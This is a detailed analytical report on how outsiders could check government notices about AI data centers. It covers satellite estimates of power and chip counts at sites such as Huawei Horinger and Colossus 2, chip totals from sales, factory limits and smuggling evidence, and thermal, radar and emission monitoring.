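Analysts can misidentify equipment before they calculate anything. When Epoch AI analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. It caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. (Its current forecast for the whole Fairwater site is 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028.) If the same confusion had turned 300 MW into 500 MW at a site where a government had declared 500 MW,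 the analysts would have had much less reason to look again.

Analysts also have to decide which buildings belong to a site. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, if they run AI hardware with the same owner or operator. The resulting boundary can still be wrong. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent building from its entry for Meta's Prometheus site, on the advice of an industry expert who knew the project, according to its changelog. A government that declared "a 500 MW data center" without a map or a list of buildings could easily end up in an argument about which buildings the figure covered.

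### Horinger, a Chinese site seen from outside

All of these examples are American sites, which come with permits, utility announcements and stock market filings. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is closer to what the US government would have to check. Huawei announced the project, so this example involves estimating power and computing capacity at a known site rather than finding a secret one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has followed the site using seven high-resolution images, free lower-resolution ones, company disclosures and a local government notice.

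Construction crews began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. The buildings in the West and South zones later got enough cooling equipment to suggest AI computing, but those in the North zone did not, so Epoch AI left the North zone out of its count.

The analysts judged whether a building was running by looking at the fans on its cooling towers. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves a colored blur. In June 2025, Epoch AI saw these blurs on the towers of Building 1, whose structure was complete, and listed the building as operational with 42 MW of IT power. In March 2026 it saw water vapor above some of the same towers, which suggested that they were still working. Building 4 had towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were blurred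 and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational too. It added Building 5 to the operational buildings in August.

| Date | Change at Horinger | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 running | 216 MW | 104,000 |
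| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 running | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Fan blur is better evidence of operation than a finished roof. The Federation of American Scientists study suggested that signs of activity at a completed site might be limited to vehicles, but Horinger shows that analysts can do somewhat better. Turning fans don't reveal how hard the chips are working or whether the halls are full, however. An operator might also run the fans as a test before most of the servers arrive.

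The precision of the dates depends on how often images are taken. Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025, and the image showing its fans running is from June, so it could have started at any time in between. This would only sometimes be precise enough for a notice that names a quarter.

Epoch AI published Ben Cottier's report on the site on November 6, 2026. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* both summarized it, and put the capacity at 286 MW for four buildings with dense cooling, three of which were operating. That figure probably describes something different from the database's 170 MW, which is Epoch AI's figure for the IT power of the three operating buildings. Epoch AI expects IT power to reach 216 MW once Building 2 is running. If 286 MW is the facility power of all four buildings,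 the peak PUE would be about 1.32, an ordinary value.

Epoch AI checked its estimate of 286 MW against the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW, 6 percent higher) and backup generators (230 MW, 20 percent lower). Both figures are compatible with the estimate, but neither is precise enough to confirm it.

The chip count depends much less on the images. Epoch AI estimates that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It derived these figures from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation. It also multiplied each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone, the Horinger New Area. Huawei's buildings might be fuller or emptier than the zone's average. If every rack were in use, the same method would give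 about a third more chips.

Both articles overstate what the images contributed when they say that Epoch AI worked from what was visible from above and not from official data. The information about the racks in use, the chip sales and the expected opening of Building 2 came from other sources. For Building 2, the analysts relied on a local government announcement of a completion filing in September and allowed three more months to install servers.

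Epoch AI also changed its figures for Horinger on the day the report came out. Its *AI data centers updates* shows that it lowered its estimates of operating IT power from 184 to 170 MW and of computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. It lowered its forecast for computing capacity from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e but raised its forecast for power slightly. None of these changes is alarming, but two governments that quoted the database a week apart could have cited different numbers for the same buildings.

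### The same power with different chips

Epoch AI's figures work out to about 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Horinger and about 1,175 at Colossus 2. The difference is mainly because Nvidia's newest chips do more work with the same electricity. Xataka reports that SemiAnalysis considers them about 2.5 times as efficient, which is close to the ratio between the two sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another site in Inner Mongolia, and the entry for Huawei's data center in Wuhu are two more Chinese examples.

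| Site | Estimated chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Google Omaha | Four types of Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Several Huawei Ascend types and Nvidia H20 | 197 MW | 53,000 | 269 |

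Wuhu also shows how much an estimate of computing capacity depends on guesses about the chips. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the site by 45 percent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. It had previously assumed about 101,000 Ascend 910C chips. The new estimate includes about 23,000 of them, together with two other Ascend types and almost 84,000 of Nvidia's H20, a much weaker chip than the H100. The estimate of power moved only from 199 to 197 MW, so even an analyst with perfect knowledge of the site's cooling could not have detected the difference.

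Buildings with the same power can differ widely in computing capacity, even within one country and company. Epoch AI puts each building in Omaha at 79 MW of IT power. It estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100e, and that the third, which opened in 2026, has 111,000. It expects a fifth building with the same power to add about 400,000 H100e in 2028, though old and new buildings could look much the same from above.

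Heim and Pilz doubted how much satellite images can reveal about a site's power and chips. Later work has partly answered their doubts about power. Estimates of capacity within a factor of 1.4 for most sites are useful, and fan blur can show that a building is running. But Epoch AI notes that a site does not necessarily run at full capacity all the time, and it is still hard to tell from a photograph how much power a site uses.

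Their doubts about chips have held up well. Epoch AI infers the type of chip from sales and ownership data, and usually calculates the number from power and type, so neither comes from the images. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests that images taken before a data hall has a roof may show, from the foundations, how many rows of racks it will hold. An analyst could use the rows to estimate the number of servers. That would help with the quantity of chips but not their type, and the study did not test the idea at either of its two sites.

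### Testing the 500 MW notice

Suppose an analyst examines the declared site and estimates 410 MW of IT power. That estimate is consistent with the notice, because if the site really has 500 MW, four in five estimates should fall between 357 and 700 MW.

The same range leaves a dishonest sender a lot of room to misstate what the site has. The table below shows how often an estimate would fall outside that range, depending on the site's true capacity. It assumes that the analyst's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80 percent of them within a factor of 1.4.

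| Actual IT power of a site declared as 500 MW | Chance that the estimate falls outside 357–700 MW |
|---|---|
| 250 MW | 91% |
| 350 MW | 53% |
| 400 MW | 35% |
| 500 MW | 20% |
| 700 MW | 51% |
| 1,000 MW | 91% |

Outside analysts would usually catch a sender who had doubled or halved the real figure. If the site actually had 350 MW, they would miss the false claim almost half the time. If it had 400 MW, an estimate outside the range would be only somewhat more likely than with an honest notice, so it would give the recipient only weak evidence of a false notice. Even a clear mismatch would not prove bad faith, because an honest sender would also face a mismatch in one of every five cases.

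The range also includes the 385 MW that the site would have if the sender had written "500 MW" and meant facility power, so one estimate from cooling equipment can't show which kind of power the sender meant.

More evidence would help if it were independent. Averaging two estimates with separate errors of this size would give a result within a factor of about 1.27 of the true value four times in five, which narrows the range to between 394 and 634 MW. Four such estimates would narrow it to between about 420 and 590 MW. In practice, the estimates would often share errors. For example, if two firms both mistook condensers for cooling towers, their estimates would be wrong even though they agreed.

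If the notice also declared computing capacity, the analyst would have much less evidence for checking that figure. 500 MW would support about 240,000 H100e with chips like those at Horinger, or about 590,000 with chips like those at Colossus 2. Including the error in the power estimate widens the range to about 170,000 to 820,000 H100e. Knowing the sender's country would narrow it, since an analyst can reasonably guess which chips that country's companies can buy, but the mixture of chips at Wuhu shows that such a guess can be far wrong.

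To make the notice more credible, a sender could include the type and number of chips. An analyst could then check whether the declared chips fit the declared power, and whether the cooling equipment outside was roughly enough for both. For example, at the power per chip in SpaceX's filing, 230,000 GB200 processors would need almost exactly 500 MW of IT power. But a dishonest sender could do the same calculation before sending the notice, so consistent figures would not show that the chips were there.

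## Counting AI chips from sales, factories and trade records

Making and selling AI chips leaves records, so analysts can estimate how many a company or country has without examining any building. They use company accounts, factory capacity, customs data and court cases. These estimates can't confirm that a particular site is full, but they give a rough national total. The recipient of a country's declaration can subtract the chips at declared sites from that total to estimate how many are unaccounted for.

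### Dividing revenue by price

The basic calculation uses a chipmaker's accounts:

Number of chips = revenue from AI hardware × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

Nvidia suits this method because it publishes its data center revenue every quarter, and its executives often say which products sold well. Epoch AI subtracts networking equipment revenue and a small amount for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip types.

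Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export controls. It sold $4.6 billion of these chips in spring 2025, around the time the US government stopped the sales. Epoch AI assumes a price between $10,000 and $13,000 per chip, with a central value of about $11,400. Dividing the revenue by these prices gives a central estimate of about 404,000 chips and a range of 354,000 to 460,000. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak performance, so the central estimate is equivalent to roughly 60,000 H100s.

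Prices for other chips are harder to establish. Reported H100 prices ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which cost more per chip. Epoch AI therefore runs its model thousands of times, each time drawing prices and other inputs at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median result and the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

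Counting Google's chips takes a longer calculation because Google designs its own, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To estimate the price of each TPU, it adds Broadcom's profit margin to the estimated manufacturing cost. Its central estimate for the newest version is $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips.

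Chinese companies vary in how much they reveal. Cambricon, a publicly traded chip designer, reported selling 117,436 units in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of those to Cambricon's main AI chip. For Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, Epoch AI combines volume estimates from other analysts.

### Assigning the chips to owners

Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't publish each customer's share. Epoch AI divides this revenue using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of the 2025 revenue, Meta 13 percent, Amazon and Google 9 percent each, and Oracle 7 to 8 percent. Because these customers probably pay 5 to 10 percent less than others, Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent. It assigns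 TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips and Nvidia's China-only models to Chinese customers.

By this method, Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimates are more precise for companies that disclose more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported 250,000 chips and 360 MW at the end of 2024, and has since published its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI used the power figures to estimate how many chips CoreWeave had in 2025, then calculated that renting them out should have brought in $4.93 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The comparison is a useful check, although it relies on assumed rental prices and assumes that customers used 80 percent of the capacity.

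Ownership doesn't show where a chip is or who uses it. Epoch AI would count an American company's chips in Malaysia as American, even if a Chinese customer were using them.

### What memory and packaging allow

Factories set a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's accounts. An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Most leading designs also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the dies with data quickly. A manufacturer then joins the parts in a step called advanced packaging. Total output cannot exceed what the scarcest of the three allows:

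Maximum number of chips = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ capacity needed per chip)

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* applies this reasoning to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The calculation starts from Epoch AI's own estimates of chip sales, which it warns may contain errors that carry through to the results. The calculation can show whether the sales estimates are physically possible, but it doesn't provide a separate count.

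Factory limits are more informative for Huawei, because export controls restrict its access to foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that specialists who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown can't reveal how many chips exist, but this one showed that Huawei was using up foreign parts it might not be able to replace. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* concludes that a stockpile of TSMC dies sustained production through 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to replace those dies, which would leave memory as the main constraint.

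Epoch AI therefore based its 2026 estimate on Huawei's sources of memory. It expects 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, which probably use slower memory that is easier to obtain. Another 430,000 would use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 would use HBM smuggled in more recently. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship that year.

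The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's total. However, 750,000 of the chips in that total come from another press report about Huawei's plans, which weakens the support the match provides. If both reports drew on the same company plan, the Journal's figure would not be an independent check on that half of the total.

### Smuggled chips

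Analysts search customs data, corporate records, indictments and advertisements for signs of chips reaching China in violation of US export controls. Sales figures and factory capacity don't show how many of these chips get there.

Analysts can look for smuggled chips by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. National trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of smuggling.

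Another method is to compare what a company imported with what it has installed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but that remains an allegation. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records along with trade data. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

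Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains by the end of 2025, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25 percent of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. That range alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each is likely to handle.

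The estimate from diversion is about 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and the estimate from resale is about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The evidence from sellers is thin. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Using these data and other reporting, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

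*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrives at 452,000 H100e through 2025, which is within Epoch AI's interval. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates could share the same mistake. They also change quickly with the news. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

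### China's total, and what a notice could omit

ChinaTalk added these chips to legal imports, Chinese production and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It attributes 904,000 H100e to Chinese chipmakers, including about 700,000 from Huawei.

| Source of China's AI computing capacity | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
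| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. Rented computing is the largest item and among the least certain, since cloud companies seldom disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. Nick Corvino, a colleague at ChinaTalk, separately estimated the total from the computing needed to train and run China's AI models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

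Official Chinese totals are hard to compare with these estimates because the totals are in operations per second. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop here means a million billion operations per second. Officials probably prefer this unit because it lets them add up many kinds of chips without using an American product as the standard.

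The conversion depends on the number format, which the comment doesn't specify. Chinese statistics on AI computing usually refer to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed. The official total equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. The 16-bit figure is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which excludes the rented capacity. If two governments compared totals without agreeing on the format, their figures could differ by a factor of two for the same computing capacity.

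The total inside the country matters most to a recipient of notices, because it limits how much the sender could have left out. Suppose China declared sites with a combined 1.5 million H100e. The central estimate would then leave about 300,000 undeclared, slightly more than one 500 MW site would hold with chips like those at Horinger. But the high ends of the three ranges for chips inside China add up to about 3 million, which would leave enough for six such sites, while the low ends add up to about 1.1 million, less than China had declared. These sums exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because the three estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

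The estimate therefore sets an upper limit on what analysts could have missed, but it doesn't show that they missed anything. Some of the unaccounted chips would be in small server rooms, in warehouses or out of service. Still, counting chips has an advantage over searching for buildings, because chips count toward the total even if their owner puts them underground or divides them among fifty sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers, but that share depended on which systems the researchers had discovered.

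### Comparing the estimates with later disclosures

The best-known check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent above and 15 percent below Huang's figures, and its combined total is within 3 percent of his. However, the test was not blind, because Epoch AI had considered Huang's figures when choosing some of its price assumptions. Epoch AI later found a coding error. Fixing it alone would have made the Hopper estimate too high, so Epoch AI also raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed.

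Amazon's Trainium2 was a fairer test, and the estimate was less accurate. In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million chips. A month later, Amazon said it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI had started from its estimates for two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. If the sites held a larger share than it assumed, the total would be too high even if the count at each site was accurate. An analyst who estimated a country's total from a few visible campuses would run the same risk.

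An estimate can also be close on the number of chips but wrong about their computing capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which versions of the TPU Google had bought. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by about 5 percent, but its estimate of their combined capacity rose by 36 percent.

The dispute over Huawei's output in 2025 had more political weight. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports export controls, reviews the competing figures. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Sources familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Blablová and Rahman, also reported a target of 400,000. Later figures were about twice as high, including an estimate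 of 812,000 from the market research firm IDC, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

| Source | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 |
| Blablová and Rahman (reported target) | 400,000 |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 |
| McGuire, "very aggressive" case | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | 800,000 |
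| IDC, later estimate | 812,000 |

The later estimates are strong evidence against the claim that Huawei shipped 200,000 chips. However, Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure might cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, and the teardown showed that many Ascend chips were not. It is still unclear how many chips Huawei could have made without foreign parts.

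Huawei has not confirmed even the figure of about 800,000. IDC's count for Cambricon, 116,000, is close to the company's own 117,436, which is encouraging. But IDC also counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.5 million H20s over the whole period when Nvidia could sell them, most of which was in 2024. IDC probably included less powerful cards, and may have done the same for Huawei. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million high-end Chinese accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent. That implies only about 900,000 from all Chinese vendors in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million, so the two firms are evidently counting different things.

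The error in McGuire's main case did not change his main conclusion. He calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

### DeepSeek's chips and training costs

Estimates for one company can be harder to test than estimates for a country. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in a technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip designed for China. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

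The low figure caused alarm in the United States, and others soon offered much larger numbers. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought legally. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. It put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

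Much of the argument about cost compared different things. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covered only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek said in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The larger numbers referred to all the chips the company could use. Both could be right, because a developer with 50,000 chips might still train one model on 2,048 of them. Anyone who read the report carefully could see that DeepSeek had not claimed to have built V3 for under $6 million in total.

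DeepSeek's papers didn't resolve the dispute over how many chips it had. A paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, put the cost of the additional training at $294,000 on 512 H800s, but again didn't give the company's total number of chips. There is reason to think that DeepSeek had many more chips than it used for V3. High-Flyer, the investment firm DeepSeek emerged from, already had 1,000 AI chips in 2019 and spent roughly $180 million on two data centers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

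National supply figures can't show which claim is right. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. A stock of 50,000 chips would be about 3 percent of that total, well within the available supply but far too small to notice in it. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek had any H100s and, if so, how many.

### Testing the Ulanqab order

Supply estimates are more useful for checking claims that involve enough chips to strain a country's production. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a 2026 Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was preparing to buy Huawei chips for a roughly one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan, and the reports don't give the number or type of chips.

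An analyst can still estimate the size of the order. Blablová and Rahman list the Ascend 910C at about 700 watts, and Epoch AI says a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. If the one gigawatt refers to facility power, the site would need about 714,000 Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 550,000 H100e. DeepSeek would more likely buy newer chips, whose power use may differ, so the estimate is rough.

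That would be nearly half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese cloud companies have also reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of the Ascend 950. Limited memory supply makes the order look harder to fill. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026, and estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only 240,000 chips that year. At that rate, making enough chips with Chinese HBM for the whole site would take about three years.

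The reported plan is still possible. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow considerably by 2028, and DeepSeek could use some chips that don't need HBM. A first phase of 100 MW would also need only about 71,000 chips. The supply estimates therefore give little reason to doubt an opening in early 2028, but they make it doubtful that the full gigawatt would be running on Huawei chips alone by then. If satellite images showed the whole site operating that early, analysts would have to consider whether it used other chips or whether they had again underestimated Huawei's output.

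## Which notified events outsiders can confirm

The example notice announces the opening of a data center, but a government could also notify a rival of other events, from the start of construction to an accident with a finished model. Outside evidence confirms a notice only if that evidence would be unlikely if the notice were false. A freshly cleared field at the announced building site meets this condition. A busy data center would look much the same whether or not a training run had started there, so an analyst could say at most that nothing contradicts a notice of one.

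| Event in the notice | Trace | Who can read it | How soon | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | Cleared land, foundations, permits | Anyone with free images | Days to weeks | Confirm |
| A site opens | Heat, water vapor, moving fans, turbine exhaust | Analysts with sharp or thermal images, or a drone | Weeks to months | Confirm that equipment is running, but not that the halls are full |
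| Capacity expands | New buildings and cooling equipment | Analysts with sharp images | Weeks to months | Confirm new buildings, but rarely new chips |
| A training run starts or ends | Pattern of power use | The operator, or someone with a meter at the site | Quickly with a meter | Fail to contradict |
| A model reaches a capability level | Test results | Anyone with access to the model | After release | Confirm for released models only |
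| An incident occurs | Victims' logs, outages, public statements | Victims and security firms | Days to months | Confirm if it harmed outsiders |
| Construction pauses | A series of unchanged images | Anyone with free images | One to several months | Confirm |
| Training pauses | Pattern of power use | The operator, or someone with a meter at the site | Quickly with a meter | Fail to contradict |

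The times are rough and assume that the analyst already knows where to look.

### Why operation is harder to read than construction

Outsiders can follow the construction of a data center in satellite images. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof, then install cooling equipment and substations. Each stage changes a large area, and most last for weeks, so satellites pass often enough to record them. Cleanview, a company that tracks American data centers, reports in its newsletter *New Look, New Tools* that some of its image sources cover every place on Earth every five days. The sender of a notification could hardly fake this evidence without doing most of the building work.

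After the building is finished, much less changes outside. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described four roofed buildings and a substation that looked complete, but Epoch AI could not confirm that the buildings were operating because crews were still fitting them out. Ruling out operation is easier. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists OpenAI's site in New Mexico as not yet operating in June 2026, because no building had a finished roof or showed signs of active cooling.

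People also disagree about what counts as opening. For the first two buildings at Abilene, SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* gives an official date of September 30, 2025, from the developer Crusoe, and a date of July 31 from an industry database. Epoch AI judged both buildings "likely fully operational" from an image taken on September 26. The July date may refer to first power and the September date to the formal opening. Both dates fall in the third quarter, so a notice that named only the quarter would have been right either way, while one that named the month could have been disputed.

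### Heat seen from satellites and drones

Thermal cameras could help show when a site is running. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its 3.5-meter-resolution thermal images can reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement.

SatVu published this claim in January 2026, when it had no working satellite. The camera on its first satellite, HotSat-1, had failed, and HotSat-2 did not launch until March 30. HotSat-2 became operational on June 29, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*.

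SatVu illustrated the claim with a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) described the activity shown as near-real-time when it released the image in December 2025, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that HotSat-1 had taken the image before the camera failed. The image does show that hot cooling equipment and substations stand out at this resolution, but it is less helpful for identifying AI because a bitcoin mine also runs halls full of hot chips.

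The early results from HotSat-2 come from the energy industry. SatVu reports in *First light, real insight* (2026) that it imaged a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. SatVu's *Hot or Not* compares two images of a gas liquefaction plant in which one unit showed no detectable heat on May 3 and clear activity on July 9. From these images alone, an analyst could tell only that the unit started sometime between those dates, a period of more than nine weeks.

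These examples make it plausible that HotSat-2 could detect the opening of a 500 MW data center. But SatVu chose them, and it has an interest in selling images. In a fairer test, analysts would use thermal images to date the openings of several data centers before seeing the real dates. The test would also include some sites that had not opened.

Independent work with thermal images is at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists study left them to future research. Friedland (2025) used free thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite in an exploratory look at a data center in Atlanta. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips and cooling run constantly.

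Thick cloud blocks the infrared light that HotSat-2 detects, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* points out that the camera also can't detect the pair of longer infrared wavelengths that scientists use to measure the sea's surface temperature. It would therefore be poorly suited to measuring warm water from a sea-cooled data center.

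Drones can fly below the clouds and take much sharper thermal images. SynMax flew one over Abilene in late 2025, found every group of heat exchangers on the first two buildings warm, and called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". The images are good evidence that something inside was producing heat, but the chips could have been doing any kind of work. Engineers also test cooling systems before a data center opens, sometimes with electric heaters in place of servers. SynMax expected the next buildings to show partial or intermittent heat during testing.

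A second flight better shows what drones can add. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports that a 52 MW unit in Red Oak, Texas, was already running on January 21, 2026, while an industry database still listed it as under construction, with a start date of February 28. A dated thermal video could have settled a dispute about whether the unit was running, and SynMax charges only $1,000 for a visit. But the report is also a sales document, and it includes no independent verification of the finding. A foreign analyst would also find it far harder to fly a drone over a data center in Inner Mongolia than over one in Texas.

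Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out their own radio waves and record the echoes. Six radar satellites with 25-centimeter resolution launched on the same rocket as HotSat-2, according to the defense publisher Janes. Radar should be useful for following construction in cloudy regions, since new walls and metal equipment change the echoes. It does not measure heat, so it would help less in judging whether the chips were running. The Federation of American Scientists study left radar for later research too.

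### Exhaust and electricity

The best independent test from space of whether a data center is operating used air pollution. Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, and Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, looked for these gases around the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures pollution over the United States every hour. Each of its pixels covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, which is far too coarse to show the plant itself but fine enough to show its plume.

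The researchers rotated the hourly measurements so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them over two weeks, which made a faint plume stand out from the background. They subtracted the pollution measured before the turbines arrived and calibrated the method against seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. The satellite estimates for those plants were too low by a factor of about 1.8, so the researchers raised their estimates for Colossus 2 accordingly.

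They first detected a plume in December 2025, after the plant began operating late that year. Emissions then rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggested that the operator was not running all of them. A photograph of the turbines would not have shown this. Average emissions after February 2026 were about 19 times what the permit for the planned permanent turbines implied, because most of the temporary turbines lacked equipment to remove nitrogen oxides.

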